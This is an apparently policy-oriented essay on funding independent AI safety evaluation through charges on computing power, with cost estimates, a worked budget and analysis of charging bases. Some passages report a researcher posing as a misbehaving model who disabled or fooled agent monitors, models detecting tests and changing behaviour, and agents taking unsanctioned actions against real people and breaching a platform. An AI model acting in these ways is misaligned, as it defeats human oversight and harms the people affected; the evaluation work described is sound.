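# Paying for independent AI safety evaluation by charging for scarce computing power

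## What independent evaluation is, how it is paid for now, and why compute is proposed as the source

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their own systems before release, and a small number of outside organisations test them too. The outside testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for behaviour that the developer did not intend. Their money comes from the developers under test, from philanthropists and from government budgets. Critics find fault with all of these. One possible remedy is to charge for the computing power that frontier AI needs and to spend the proceeds on evaluators who owe the developers nothing. ("Frontier" is the field's word for the most capable general-purpose models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them.)

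### What an evaluation involves

An evaluator typically gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned. Evaluators may also examine the developer and its safety procedures. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), testing can be a cycle in which the developer fixes what the testers found and the testers try again, before the developer decides whether to release the model.

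In early 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, carried out an unusually deep assessment, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). Its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how those companies use them. They used six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and with modest effort disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Overall, METR found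 that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

Most evaluators get much less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release and received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behavior. Funding an evaluation therefore buys evidence, of uneven quality,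 about whether a model is safe.

The work could also become much larger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for audits that verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess the whole organisation, including its information security and its internal use of models. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. How much money the field needs depends heavily on which level it aims for.

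### What makes an evaluator independent

An independent evaluator tests an AI system without belonging to the system's developer or depending on the developer's approval for its income. Dependence is harder to check than ownership, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract, or for early access to the next model, has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer regardless of what its accounts show.

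METR is a good test of the definition. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier company employees, but it still relies on developers' computing power because it uses large quantities of free tokens from them. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes, and developers normally bill customers for them.) In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this free use, together with its work on non-public models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

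Independent evaluation depends on more than funding. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, companies to accept standard terms so that they cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and people who move between industry and audit jobs to observe a cooling-off period. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests and what the public gets to read. Companies would keep most of that control even if evaluators had a new source of funds, and a well-funded evaluator can still do very little without access to the model.

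### Who pays now

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) noted that even if third-party auditing benefits society, someone has to pay for it. They listed the audited companies, large firms in the industry and taxpayers as candidates, but did not choose among them. They recommended a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits, and mentioned the possibility of a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to provide the oversight. Separately, they asked governments to pay for more computing power for academics, so that people outside industry could check industry's claims.

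The question is still open six years later. Miles Brundage, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits and has itself taken donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. His 2026 paper with colleagues still calls for people to urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also said that "the problem, as always, is money" in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

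Developers pay for some independent evaluation by commissioning tests. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for outside evaluation. OpenAI has said in a public post, quoted by CNBC, that it is finalising its own contracts with outside assessors. There is a reasonable case for paying this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that third-party assessments can confirm a company's findings, use independent methods and add expertise the company lacks.

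The company being evaluated chooses its evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Accenture already has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the adoption of its tools by large firms, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could take its business to another. The comparison illustrates the incentive but does not measure how much it has actually influenced AI evaluators.

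Philanthropy is the second source, and METR is again an example. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised roughly $38 million for a joint evaluation effort by METR and the research organisation RAND, and about $17 million of that went to METR's share of the work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) regard such support as unpredictable and too small for the field they think is needed.

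Philanthropic money may also be less independent of the AI industry than it looks. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the funder's next and much larger wave of giving depends on two stock-market listings. If that is right, some evaluators' budgets will depend on what investors think of AI companies, even though no company funds them directly.

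Governments also run testing institutes. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for the federal government. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of such institutes, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to third-party evaluators as well. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as the network's first such document (AISI, 2026). Public and philanthropic funding overlap. For example, METR lists AISI among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

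A public institute does not need a developer's approval for its budget, so it meets the definition of independence better than most, but it may still need the developer's consent to carry out evaluations. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, and that industry sources told the *New York Times* that the current administration had "sidelined" it. Pay is also a problem. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) says that governments often struggle to compete with private firms for AI talent and that much of the capacity for oversight lacks funds.

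### Compute and why it is scarce

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or test AI systems. It comes from specialised chips called accelerators, which data centres run by the thousand. Customers usually rent compute by the accelerator-hour, which is one chip for one hour. Engineers measure the total computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, and so does running the finished model each time a user sends a query, which is called inference. Evaluators also need compute for inference, because testing an agent requires running it.

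Usable compute requires advanced chips, very fast memory, and a building with cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity. A shortage of any one of these leaves the others idle. Few manufacturers can make the most advanced chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Few firms make the memory, which must sit beside the processor in each accelerator.

Electricity is the clearest example of how slowly the supply of compute responds to demand. Utilities have to build for data centres before they know how much power the centres will use, and Faivre and Cen describe how households can end up paying if the utilities guess wrong. Ohio's utility regulator now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Companies that buy power on those terms are planning years ahead. A developer that needs more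 compute next month will mostly have to take it from its other work.

Some evidence suggests that this choice has already become uncomfortable. In 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. One reason was the worry that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers properly while also supplying the government. Officials were therefore treating compute as something that one user gets at another's expense. This is a second-hand account of a worry about one company, and it doesn't measure the global shortage of chips, memory or power.

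Economists have begun to model the same trade-off. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that divides a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses, and either choice leaves customers without some services. The model covers only transfers within the company, but the same trade-off would apply to compute that a developer had to give to an outside evaluator.

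Compute is proposed as the source of funding partly because it is scarce. When supply cannot expand, buyers bid the price above what the supplier needs to keep supplying, and economists call the excess a scarcity rent. In theory, a charge that falls only on this rent raises money without reducing supply. It is harder to determine whether current prices contain much rent and whether a real charge would fall on it.

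A charge on compute would also tend to raise more money as developers train and run more AI, which is the activity that needs testing. Compute use leaves records too, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) suggests that compute providers could verify what AI companies report to tax authorities.

The most distinctive argument for compute as the source is that evaluators lack it. According to Hatheway, nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and researchers outside the companies rely on corporate partnerships for the compute they need. A government could let firms pay the charge in accelerator-hours instead of money (payment in kind) and pass the hours to evaluators. This would replace only part of what developers now give METR as a favour, because evaluators would still need access to developers' closed models. Evaluators' funding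 would also still depend on the industry, since revenue from the charge would fall if spending on AI collapsed.

### Royalty, lease and levy

A compute charge is any compulsory or contractual payment that depends on the sale, ownership or use of compute. Its base is the quantity or value that officials use to calculate the payment, such as revenue or accelerator-hours. The charge can take the form of a royalty, a lease or a levy. To see how these differ, suppose a company runs a data centre on public land and earns $500 million a year by renting out its accelerators.

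Under a royalty, the company owes the government a share of what the site produces in return for the right to use the site. At 1 percent, it pays $5 million this year, and $2.5 million next year if its revenue halves. It could also pay in kind, by giving the government one of every hundred accelerator-hours.

Under a lease, the company pays rent for a fixed term, say $5 million a year for 20 years, whether business is good or bad. The government can attach conditions, such as requiring the company to keep some machines available for public testing. The company's right to the site ends with the term, and the parties can then negotiate a new deal.

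Under a levy, the legislature orders every data centre above a certain size, whether on public or private land, to pay an assessment of, say, a few cents per accelerator-hour. A company on private land owes it even though it has received nothing from the state in return.

A designer could set a levy, a royalty or a rent to raise the same $5 million in an ordinary year, so the legal basis matters more than the arithmetic. A government can collect a royalty or a rent only where it controls something the company wants. A levy reaches the whole industry but requires a statute, and therefore a legislative majority. Whatever the form, the money reliably helps evaluators only if the law also earmarks it, or restricts it to a stated purpose. Otherwise it goes into the general budget, and evaluators have to compete for it with other public causes.

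### Taxing AI and paying evaluators

Two groups of writers have come close to this idea from different starting points. The first group wants to tax AI. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax could make companies pay for the harms they cause, redistribute gains, and fund the capacity to regulate. The third reason is the closest link between the two debates. They note that many proposals for AI regulation rely on monitoring, auditing and expertise that lack secure funding, and argue that a tax on the AI sector could provide it. Their argument covers oversight in general, which includes independent evaluation.

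Most of the American tax measures that Faivre and Cen describe are meant to fund things other than independent evaluation. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would collect contributions from technology firms for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. This is close to a charge on compute, because electricity use rises with the work the machines do, but Faivre and Cen do not describe it as a source of money for evaluators.

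The second group starts from the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues list eight enacted or proposed American measures on independent verification, including an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by financially independent auditors from 2028. The main provisions they list include licences, registers, pilot schemes and audit duties, but none includes a charge on compute.

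Their own plan would legally require companies to pay into a pooled fund. A separate administrator would choose and assign the evaluators and pay them from the fund. The fee would vary with the expected workload and the complexity of the assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a related scheme, in which a federal clearinghouse would assign auditors to companies and an opt-in industry fee would finance the system.

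Koivula and Tlaie's proposal comes closest to funding evaluation from compute. They suggest that each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels they assume. Much of that spending buys chips and data centres, so the contribution would roughly follow the growth of compute. But it would be voluntary, so a company could stop paying when an evaluator displeased it.

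One search of news reports and one of research preprints found no law or formal proposal that earmarks revenue from compute for independent evaluation. Such a law or proposal may still exist, since both searches could easily have missed something like a clause in a state budget bill. For now, judging how such a charge would work means reasoning from related proposals, economic models and charges that other industries already pay.

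## How much money independent evaluation needs

In mid-2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment giving CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year, five times the amount in his own bill. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he then withdrew it, saying that it wasn't possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. Anyone who sets a compute charge will also have to work out how much evaluators need, because a sensible rate depends on the sum to be raised. One way to estimate that sum is to list what evaluators have to buy, price each item, and multiply by the amount of testing the law requires.

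### What evaluators spend now

AISI, the British institute, is far better funded than CAISI. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gives AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it describes as enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), but the announcement gives no period for spending it. If AISI spread the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its yearly budget would rise to £100 million.

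Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate AISI's planned £60 million is about $80 million. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year, and the House science committee has advanced it unanimously. CAISI's next budget was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had only a draft of the 2027 spending bill for the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department.

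AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI, according to these official figures. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the ratio at almost six in July 2026 and reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff. It also reported that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Money may not fully explain that difference, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

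Most of the available figures for private evaluators are for gifts, such as METR's $17 million from the Audacious Project and Redwood Research's $36 million grant. A nonprofit may spend a gift over several years and usually has other income, so neither figure is an annual budget.

Even a true annual budget can leave out some of the cost. The UK government plans to guarantee AISI dedicated access to public compute, and if another budget pays for that compute, AISI's £60 million budget understates the resources it uses. METR's accounts similarly leave out the value of the tokens it gets for free. AISI also spends part of its money on research, so dividing its budget by the number of models it tests would not give the cost of a test. A designer of the scheme has to estimate that cost by adding up the cost of each part of a test.

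### What an evaluation costs, item by item

Staff are probably the largest expense. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Obernolte's committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. Evaluators therefore compete with developers for some staff, and developers' salaries affect how much evaluators have to pay. Kalkar and colleagues also want teams to include interviewers, data scientists and specialists in the setting where people will use the system, as well as technical testers.

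Compute for test runs matters more than it used to, because evaluators now test agents on long tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI gave frontier models increasingly large token allowances on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and healthcare. About 8 percent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with allowances of 10 million tokens or more. No model broke through one simulated network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Extra tokens helped little on the healthcare test, where agents get no feedback to help them correct their mistakes.

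Suppose an evaluator has a suite of 300 tasks and lets a model attempt each one ten times, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. The whole suite costs at most $37,500 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and at most $750,000 with a limit of 50 million. When AISI raised its token limit by the same amount, its estimate of the longest cyber task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. An evaluator that kept the lower limit to save $700,000 could seriously underestimate how dangerous a model was.

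Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* estimates the cost of running one particular test. Using AISI's results, Bowley calculated that each successful attack on a simulated network by Anthropic's Mythos model cost about $2,900 to $3,500. This includes the cost of failed runs, since Mythos completed all 32 steps in only three of ten attempts. Bowley estimated that a human expert would cost $1,750 to $2,625, assuming 14 hours of work. At the same hourly rates, AISI's estimate of 20 hours gives $2,500 to $3,800, so the human is no longer clearly cheaper. These are rough estimates from a personal blog, and they cover only running the test, which AISI had already paid to build.

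Evaluators also pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks as the model, which gives them a human baseline to compare the model's score with. At Bowley's rates, having five experts attempt a single 20-hour task would cost $12,500 to $19,000, but the evaluator can reuse that baseline for every later model given the same test.

New tests cost more than baselines. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals until April 2025 for harder tests of AI agents and for research on evaluation methods. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

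Laboratory studies are harder to price. Testing whether a model helps people do dangerous biology may require volunteers, trained supervisors and a suitable laboratory. The British government is spending £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, but that lab will look for biological threats in the world, which is a much bigger job than testing a model. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits. Public laboratories can end up relying on the companies for access to models, just as METR can.

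Evaluators need secure facilities because testing is dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 during which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Secure facilities require isolated networks and staff to watch them, and an evaluator has to pay for both even in months when it has no model to test.

A budget also has to cover work that can't be scheduled in advance. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested, so an updated model needs another review. They propose a protected reserve for retests, replication of disputed results and incident response. Neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, gives some idea of what a serious response capacity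 costs. Professional Security's *Budget comments* puts the unit's funding at £40 million, or about $54 million.

### How the law sets the amount of work

A mandate sets the minimum number of evaluations by specifying which developers must undergo them and how often. Of the American measures that Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted by October 2026, only Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo recurring audits. It was enacted in July, and its annual audits, which cover catastrophic risks, begin in 2028. Another measure, California's SB 813, lets organisations apply for official recognition as evaluators but does not oblige any developer to hire one.

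Two proposals in Congress are more demanding. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also provides for two audits a year. Neither had become law by October.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER AI Act, the number of scheduled evaluations per developer would rise from one a year to two, or possibly three, depending on whether Illinois would accept a federal assessment in place of its own. The Great American draft would override some state laws on AI governance, and if Illinois's SB 315 were among them, the federal audits would replace the state one. A designer should settle this before calculating the budget, because it could change the largest part by half.

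Anthropic has also proposed a draft bill, AEGIS, to Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. This threshold concerns what happens after a bad result, so a designer can't use it to work out how many evaluations to pay for.

### A worked example

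The annual budget can be written as a simple sum:

(developers × evaluations a year × cost per evaluation + retests + standing costs) × (1 + reserve rate)

The low case estimates the cost of what Illinois has already enacted, and the high case estimates the cost of the schedule in the FRONTIER AI Act plus retests when models change. The quantities and prices in the table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method, though some are based on evidence. The low case covers four developers because METR's 2026 assessment covered four, while the high case allows for ten. The hourly rates for human baselines are Bowley's, and the prices of new tests fall within Open Philanthropy's range. The figures for salaries, facilities and laboratory studies have no comparable source.

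The low case assumes eight staff working for three months. One month is for testing, in line with the 20 business days often necessary according to the AEF-1 standard, and two are for preparation and writing. The high case assumes 20 staff working for six months, which amounts to a permanent team for each developer if there are two evaluations a year. The cost per person includes pay, benefits and overheads.

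Both cases assume 300 tasks, ten attempts at each, and a compute price of $5 per million tokens. The low case allows 10 million tokens per attempt, and the high case allows 100 million. The high case also adds 20 week-long tasks at a billion tokens per attempt.

| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 10 |
| Full evaluations per developer each year | 1 | 2 |
| Staff per evaluation | 2 person-years at $400,000: $0.8m | 10 person-years at $600,000: $6.0m |
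| Compute per evaluation | 30 billion tokens: $0.15m | 500 billion tokens: $2.5m |
| Cost per evaluation | $0.95m | $8.5m |
| **All full evaluations** | **$3.8m** | **$170m** |
| Retests after updates | None | 4 per developer, each at a quarter of the full cost: $85m |
| Permanent research and management staff | 20 people: $8m | 100 people: $60m |
| Human baselines | 100 tasks, 3 experts, 8 hours each, $125 an hour: $0.3m | 200 tasks, 5 experts, 40 hours each, $190 an hour: $7.6m |
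| New tests | 5 projects at $1m: $5m | 10 projects at $5m: $50m |
| Secure facilities | $3m | $20m |
| Laboratory studies | 1 study at $2m: $2m | 4 studies at $5m: $20m |
| **Subtotal** | **$22.1m** | **$412.6m** |
| Reserve | 10 percent: $2.2m | 20 percent: $82.5m |
| **Annual total** | **$24.3m** | **$495.1m** |

The low total is about $24 million a year and the high total about $500 million. The rest of the analysis uses $500 million as the reference budget because the high figure is safer to plan with. Evaluators who ran short would have to ask developers for favours again, whereas a fund with money left over could ask for less the following year.

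The totals differ so much because several assumptions change at once. In the high case, 400 person-years of work cost $240 million before the reserve. If each person cost $400,000 instead of $600,000, the high total would fall to about $400 million. With five developers instead of ten, it would be about $340 million. If tokens cost twice as much, it would rise to about $585 million. Uncertainty about pay therefore matters roughly as much as uncertainty about compute.

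Other people's numbers offer a rough check. The low total is close to the $20 million in H.R. 9363. The high total is about six times AISI's planned budget and five times what Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need, but neither institution has to audit ten companies twice a year. The high total also comes to $50 million per developer, the top of the range Koivula and Tlaie suggested each company might contribute. That match is partly luck, because they based their range on companies' capital spending and not on the cost of testing.

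Nobody could spend $500 million well in the first year, because the high case requires about 400 skilled people and the current pool is small. A fund's spending would have to rise toward that amount as training programs produced more evaluators.

### Why the need may grow faster than inflation

AISI earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued for a year, the longest useful test tasks would become almost six times as long. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises in proportion to the time the task takes a human, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so those tasks would need roughly three and a half to six times as many tokens. This relationship is based only on cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around it. Lower token prices could offset much of the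 increase in cost.

Cheaper tokens would not reduce the cost of human baselines, which depends on how long experts work. If the baseline tasks in the high case took a month (160 hours) instead of a week (40 hours), the baselines would cost about $30 million instead of $7.6 million. Evaluators might use fewer experts or fewer tasks to save money, but then they would know less precisely how a model compares with a person.

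More frequent releases would require more retests. In the high case, each retest costs a little over $2 million, so one more significant update a year from each of ten developers would add about $21 million, or $25 million with the reserve. Counting only the audits scheduled by law would leave out this increase, because their number would stay the same.

Old tests also wear out. Once every leading model answers a question correctly, the question no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers say that the test is saturated. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the effect by writing a system's test score as

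s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is its true quality, ξ is a systematic error (for instance because the questions leaked into its training data), ε is random noise and B is the validity of the test. The variance of the noise term is proportional to 1/B², so if validity halves, this part of the variance quadruples.

In the model, a question adds most to B when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems. Questions that are much too easy add little, as do questions that every system fails or that developers have already trained for. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing new questions at the level of the best systems, and few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that a question's cost rises with its difficulty at an increasing rate. If systems improve steadily, each round of replacement questions then costs more than the last, by a growing amount.

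The rising cost is an assumption of the model, which also fixes a price for each level of difficulty and so ignores the possibility that AI tools will help experts write hard questions more cheaply. But saturation is well documented. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its introduction. Esposito and Zhang also argue that private test-makers will invest too little in replacements because they capture only part of the benefit that a valid test brings to everyone else. If they are right, the $50 million for new tests in the high case is among the budget lines a common fund has most reason to protect, even though no audit statute in Illinois or Congress sets a schedule for it.

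## Choosing what to charge and who pays

A 1 percent charge raises $500 million a year only if the base it applies to is worth $50 billion a year. A government could charge for compute when a supplier sells the chips, when a data centre connects them to the grid, for each hour they run, for the arithmetic in a training run, for the tokens a finished model generates, or on the data centre's revenue. These six bases differ in who pays, how an official could check the amount, and how easily a company could avoid the charge.

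What to charge and who pays depend on the purpose of the charge. According to Faivre and Cen, a charge meant to discourage a harm should fall on the harmful activity, or on the closest thing officials can measure, and firms must be able to cut back on it. A charge meant to share gains can fall where the gains accrue, such as on profits. To fund oversight, they suggest charging for something that reflects the scale or type of activity that makes oversight necessary, such as frontier training compute or high-risk deployments. They would also keep the rate as low as the purpose allows.

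The charge is meant to pay for independent evaluation, so nobody has to put a dollar value on the harm that AI might do. But the fund loses money if firms cut back on whatever is being charged for, which is what a corrective tax is meant to make them do. The ideal base for the charge is therefore something that grows with the risk and that firms have little reason or opportunity to reduce.

### Which properties of compute help a tax collector

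Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it has very few suppliers. Data, algorithms and talent score worse on these properties overall. They focus mainly on regulation, and a property that helps a regulator find a dangerous project may not help a tax office calculate a bill.

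A tax office can find the payer more easily because frontier training facilities are hard to hide. They hold thousands of chips, can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and can need permits and a large power connection. An owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, but few would do so to avoid a small charge. Measuring AI use is harder because most data centres also host ordinary computing. To charge for AI use alone, the operator would have to monitor its customers' work, which raises privacy concerns. A charge on the building's capacity avoids this problem.

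Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. A law could therefore require a cloud company to suspend a developer that hadn't paid. Royalties and leases depend on the same ability to withhold access. Excludability helps much less when a developer owns its chips, because no supplier can cut it off. The state would then have to rely on ordinary tax enforcement, or on its control of the data center's permits and electricity.

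Quantifiability carries over best to charging, because officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. But a chip count only measures how much computing a company could do, and a charge on use also requires knowing how long the chips ran. Chips also improve, so an hour on this year's accelerator provides more computation than an hour on an old one. A rough measure is enough for a regulator that only wants to know which companies are large, but a charge needs a more exact one because taxpayers will dispute the amount.

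A charge on computing power would cost little to collect because a handful of firms dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common accelerators. However, TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so most governments could charge for their products only when they are imported. Suppliers with few competitors may also be able to pass the charge on to their customers.

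### Charging for chips, megawatts or hours

With a charge on chips, the seller or importer pays once, and invoices and customs declarations prove the amount. A developer could avoid it by renting chips in another country. Google designs some of the accelerators it uses instead of buying them from a designer like Nvidia, so the law would have to charge for those when the manufacturer delivers them or when they are imported. The fund would also receive nothing in a year when companies bought no chips, even if they were still using the chips they already had to train models that needed testing.

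Charging for installed capacity gives a steadier income. The operator of a data centre would pay for each megawatt it can draw, whether the chips are rented or owned, and power contracts and permits would prove the figure. An operator could still avoid the charge by building abroad, or by dividing a site into smaller ones that stay below a threshold. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on electricity used rewards efficiency, while one on reserved capacity rewards steady demand. Neither tax follows the risk closely, because a data centre that streams films would owe as much as one of the same size that trains a model capable of hacking.

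Accelerator-hours come closer to the activity that evaluators examine, because they rise with training, experiments and inference. The operator's usage logs would record the hours, which could be checked against the customer's bill when chips are rented. The law would have to specify whether idle hours count. Officials would have to trust or inspect the logs to exclude idle hours. Including them would require only the number of chips and how long the operator had them, but companies would then pay for time when their chips did no computation.

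The law would also have to weight the hours by the speed of the chip. Otherwise a company could halve its bill by doing the same work on chips twice as fast. Even then, the weighting wouldn't account for what the chips were used for, so a hospital analysing scans would pay the same rate as a frontier developer unless the law exempted it.

### Why training FLOP makes a better threshold than a base

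Training FLOP looks like the natural base for a charge aimed at frontier developers, because each developer would pay according to the computation used to train its model. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so could pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate a model's training FLOP.

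One way is to start from the hardware:

C = N × H × L × U

Here C is training compute, N is the number of chips, H is each chip's theoretical peak speed, L is the length of the run and U is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The other way is to start from the model:

C = 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) active at each step, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

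The estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are consistent with each other. The model has 405 billion parameters, and the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A more detailed calculation gives slightly more, 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent of peak, training would have taken about 67 days, which is plausible because such runs usually last two to four months.

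The 40 percent is an assumption, though, and achieved utilisation typically ranges from 20 to 60 percent. An auditor who knew the number of chips and the dates but not the utilisation could be wrong by a factor of up to three. Even when analysts guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agree within a factor of two, which is good enough for a threshold that most models fall well below or well above. But the same error in a charge could mean billing a company $20 million when it owed $10 million.

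Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require both estimates and compare them. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but a tax office would need a much stricter test. Regulators could also compare the figures with electricity use, or ask cloud companies for records of a customer's workloads. Those records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated or the same firm, or when the developer splits its work across several providers. Chips that log their own activity might eventually solve the problem, but the technology for a complete system doesn't exist yet.

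Even with a perfect log, someone has to decide what counts as training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Leaving out the computation used to generate moves would shrink the total by a factor of more than 500. Erben and colleagues would count that computation because the games were useful mainly for training that program. They would not count computation used to generate synthetic data (training material written by other models) that a developer could reuse elsewhere, although the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model.

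They would also leave out failed experiments. Their default rule would count only the largest model if a developer combined ten, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, but have seen no evidence that it happens. A charge on every FLOP would give developers a new reason to hide computation this way.

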